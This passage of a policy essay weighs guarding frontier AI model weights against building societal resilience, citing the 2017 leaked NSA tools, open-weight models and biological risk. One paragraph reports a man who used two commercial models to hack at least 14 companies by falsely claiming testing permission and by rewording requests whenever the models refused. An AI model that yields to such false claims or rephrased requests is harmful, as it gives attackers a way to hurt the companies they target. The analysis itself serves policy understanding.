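These are good reasons to expect some failures, but imperfect security can still affect who gets a model and when. Level 3 would keep out most criminals, even if a few spy agencies got through. A state that stole a model might keep it secret, as Buckeye did with its few NSA tools, which would probably do less harm than publishing it. But if a Russian intelligence service was behind the Shadow Brokers, as many people believe, then a state has already chosen to publish stolen NSA tools.

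### Using the time before others catch up

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 that governments can't indefinitely stop dangerous AI abilities from spreading. When a leading model first gains such an ability, there is a period before cheaper models have it too. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and thinks governments should use it to prepare.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) sorts such preparations into three kinds: avoiding a harmful use of AI, defending against it, and remedying the damage afterwards. In the 2017 attacks, criminal charges were an attempt to avoid further use of the tools; patches and separate networks were defences; and Maersk's rebuilding of its computers was a remedy.

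In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected way of managing AI's risks and say it "must become central". They expect very capable models to remain widely available. Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience at greater length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but AI has no such physical bottleneck. A policy that relies on keeping models out of the wrong hands could fail after one breakthrough that made training cheaper.

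They also point to the history of computer worms. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their operating systems, testing code automatically and getting better at distributing patches. Governments didn't restrict access to computers in response. The companies' measures help against any attacker, whether the attacker's tool was stolen, bought or downloaded for free.

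The 2017 attacks support this argument, but they also show that people can waste a buffer, as many NHS trusts did in the weeks before WannaCry. Kapoor and Narayanan name hospitals, schools and power grids among the places most at risk from AI, and these are often the least able to act quickly. They concede that the US government is not known for competence at the slow work of funding and coordination that resilience requires.

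Their other precedent is programs that search automatically for flaws. These programs have outperformed people at this for years and are free to download, but defenders benefited most because they had better access to the systems being tested. The precedent is less reassuring than they suggest, because most of these programs find a flaw and leave a person to work out how to exploit it, while the best models of 2026 can often do both.

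Adaptation and security also depend on each other. If free models catch up after nine months, defenders have that long to prepare only if the weights stay safe. If somebody steals the weights in the third month, defenders face the first hostile user six months early. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. Guarding the weights is worth more if defenders plan to use that time to prepare than if they hope the weights will stay secret.

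### Whether open models make restriction pointless

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so nobody needs to steal it. Uren (2026), in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that these models are now so good that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to spend less effort on safeguards and export bans and more on securing their own and companies' systems.

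One of his examples is Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.2. An independent evaluation found that it competed with both on structured cybersecurity tasks.

Uren's other main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. Researchers at OALABS obtained the man's working files. He often gave only vague instructions, and the models filled in the details, including the exploit code. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got around each refusal by rewording the request. Uren thinks the man could now do the same work with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model.

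This argument is persuasive about ordinary hacking, which no longer requires a stolen model, but less so about the hardest attacks. The evaluation that was favorable to Kimi also found it weaker than the two American models at discovering and exploiting flaws, the abilities that would matter most for making another EternalBlue.

A test by the security company AISLE offers some support for Uren's view. Nolan reports that AISLE showed open models several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted, some of them decades old, and found that the models could have detected them. But AISLE's researchers already knew where the flaws were and gave the models only the relevant pieces of code. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan says the hard part is finding a flaw among millions of lines of code and confirming that it leads to a real exploit.

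Suppose somebody splits a program of ten million lines into 10,000 pieces, one of which is dangerous. An open model always flags the dangerous piece, but also flags 5 percent of the safe ones. That leaves the user with about 500 false alarms and one real flaw. An expert with good software for testing each alarm could sort through them, but a beginner would probably give up. A model that also tests the alarms gives the beginner much of the expert's ability.

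A lag of only a few months can also matter. On the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, one generation of OpenAI models failed and the next succeeded. If open models are one generation behind, securing the newest weights still keeps an important capability from attackers for a while.

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning three days before Uren's article. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote of AI's effects on cyberattack and defence in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They also said AI offers powerful tools for defence, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*. Uren takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think they can keep these AI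 abilities from attackers. That is a good reason to prepare quickly, but if defenders have only months, a theft that left them even less time would do serious harm.

### Software flaws and biological weapons

Uren's argument is about hacking, where defenders can at least fix the flaws a model finds. But a thief might use one copy of a stolen model to look for flaws in Windows and another to plan a biological weapon.

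In the software case, Microsoft can run the same model on the same code, find many of the same flaws and send a patch to computers worldwide. The thief can attack as soon as an exploit works, without needing anything physical. Speed therefore matters for both attack and defense, and the lesson of 2017 applies fairly well.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attacker who has the model's advice still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from instructions. Each requirement gives the authorities a chance to intervene that they did not have with WannaCry. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can check what customers order, and governments can track dangerous materials.

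If somebody releases a dangerous pathogen, there is no patch like MS17-010 to stop it. Doctors can't immunize people in advance against a disease nobody has identified, even if they have the same model as the attacker. A vaccine is the closest equivalent to a patch, but it takes much longer. Britain approved its first Covid-19 vaccine almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and vaccinating most adults took many more months. Deaths also can't be reversed the way companies can restore lost files from backups.

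Partial coverage is also less useful for DNA screening than for software patching. Patching most computers slows a worm, but if 19 of 20 DNA suppliers check their orders, an attacker who knows which one doesn't can order from it. The checks would still stop less informed attackers, and a suspicious order could alert the police, but nearly every supplier needs to check orders to stop a determined attacker.

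Stockpiles of protective equipment and better ventilation can reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, including unknown ones, much as separate networks can slow malware that exploits an unknown flaw. But these defences take years to put in place, while a software company can often write a patch in weeks. Keeping a model's weights secure for nine months might allow enough time to fix many of the software flaws the model can find, but probably not to prepare a country for a new pathogen. The case for guarding the weights is therefore much stronger for a model that could help make biological weapons than for one whose main danger is finding software flaws.
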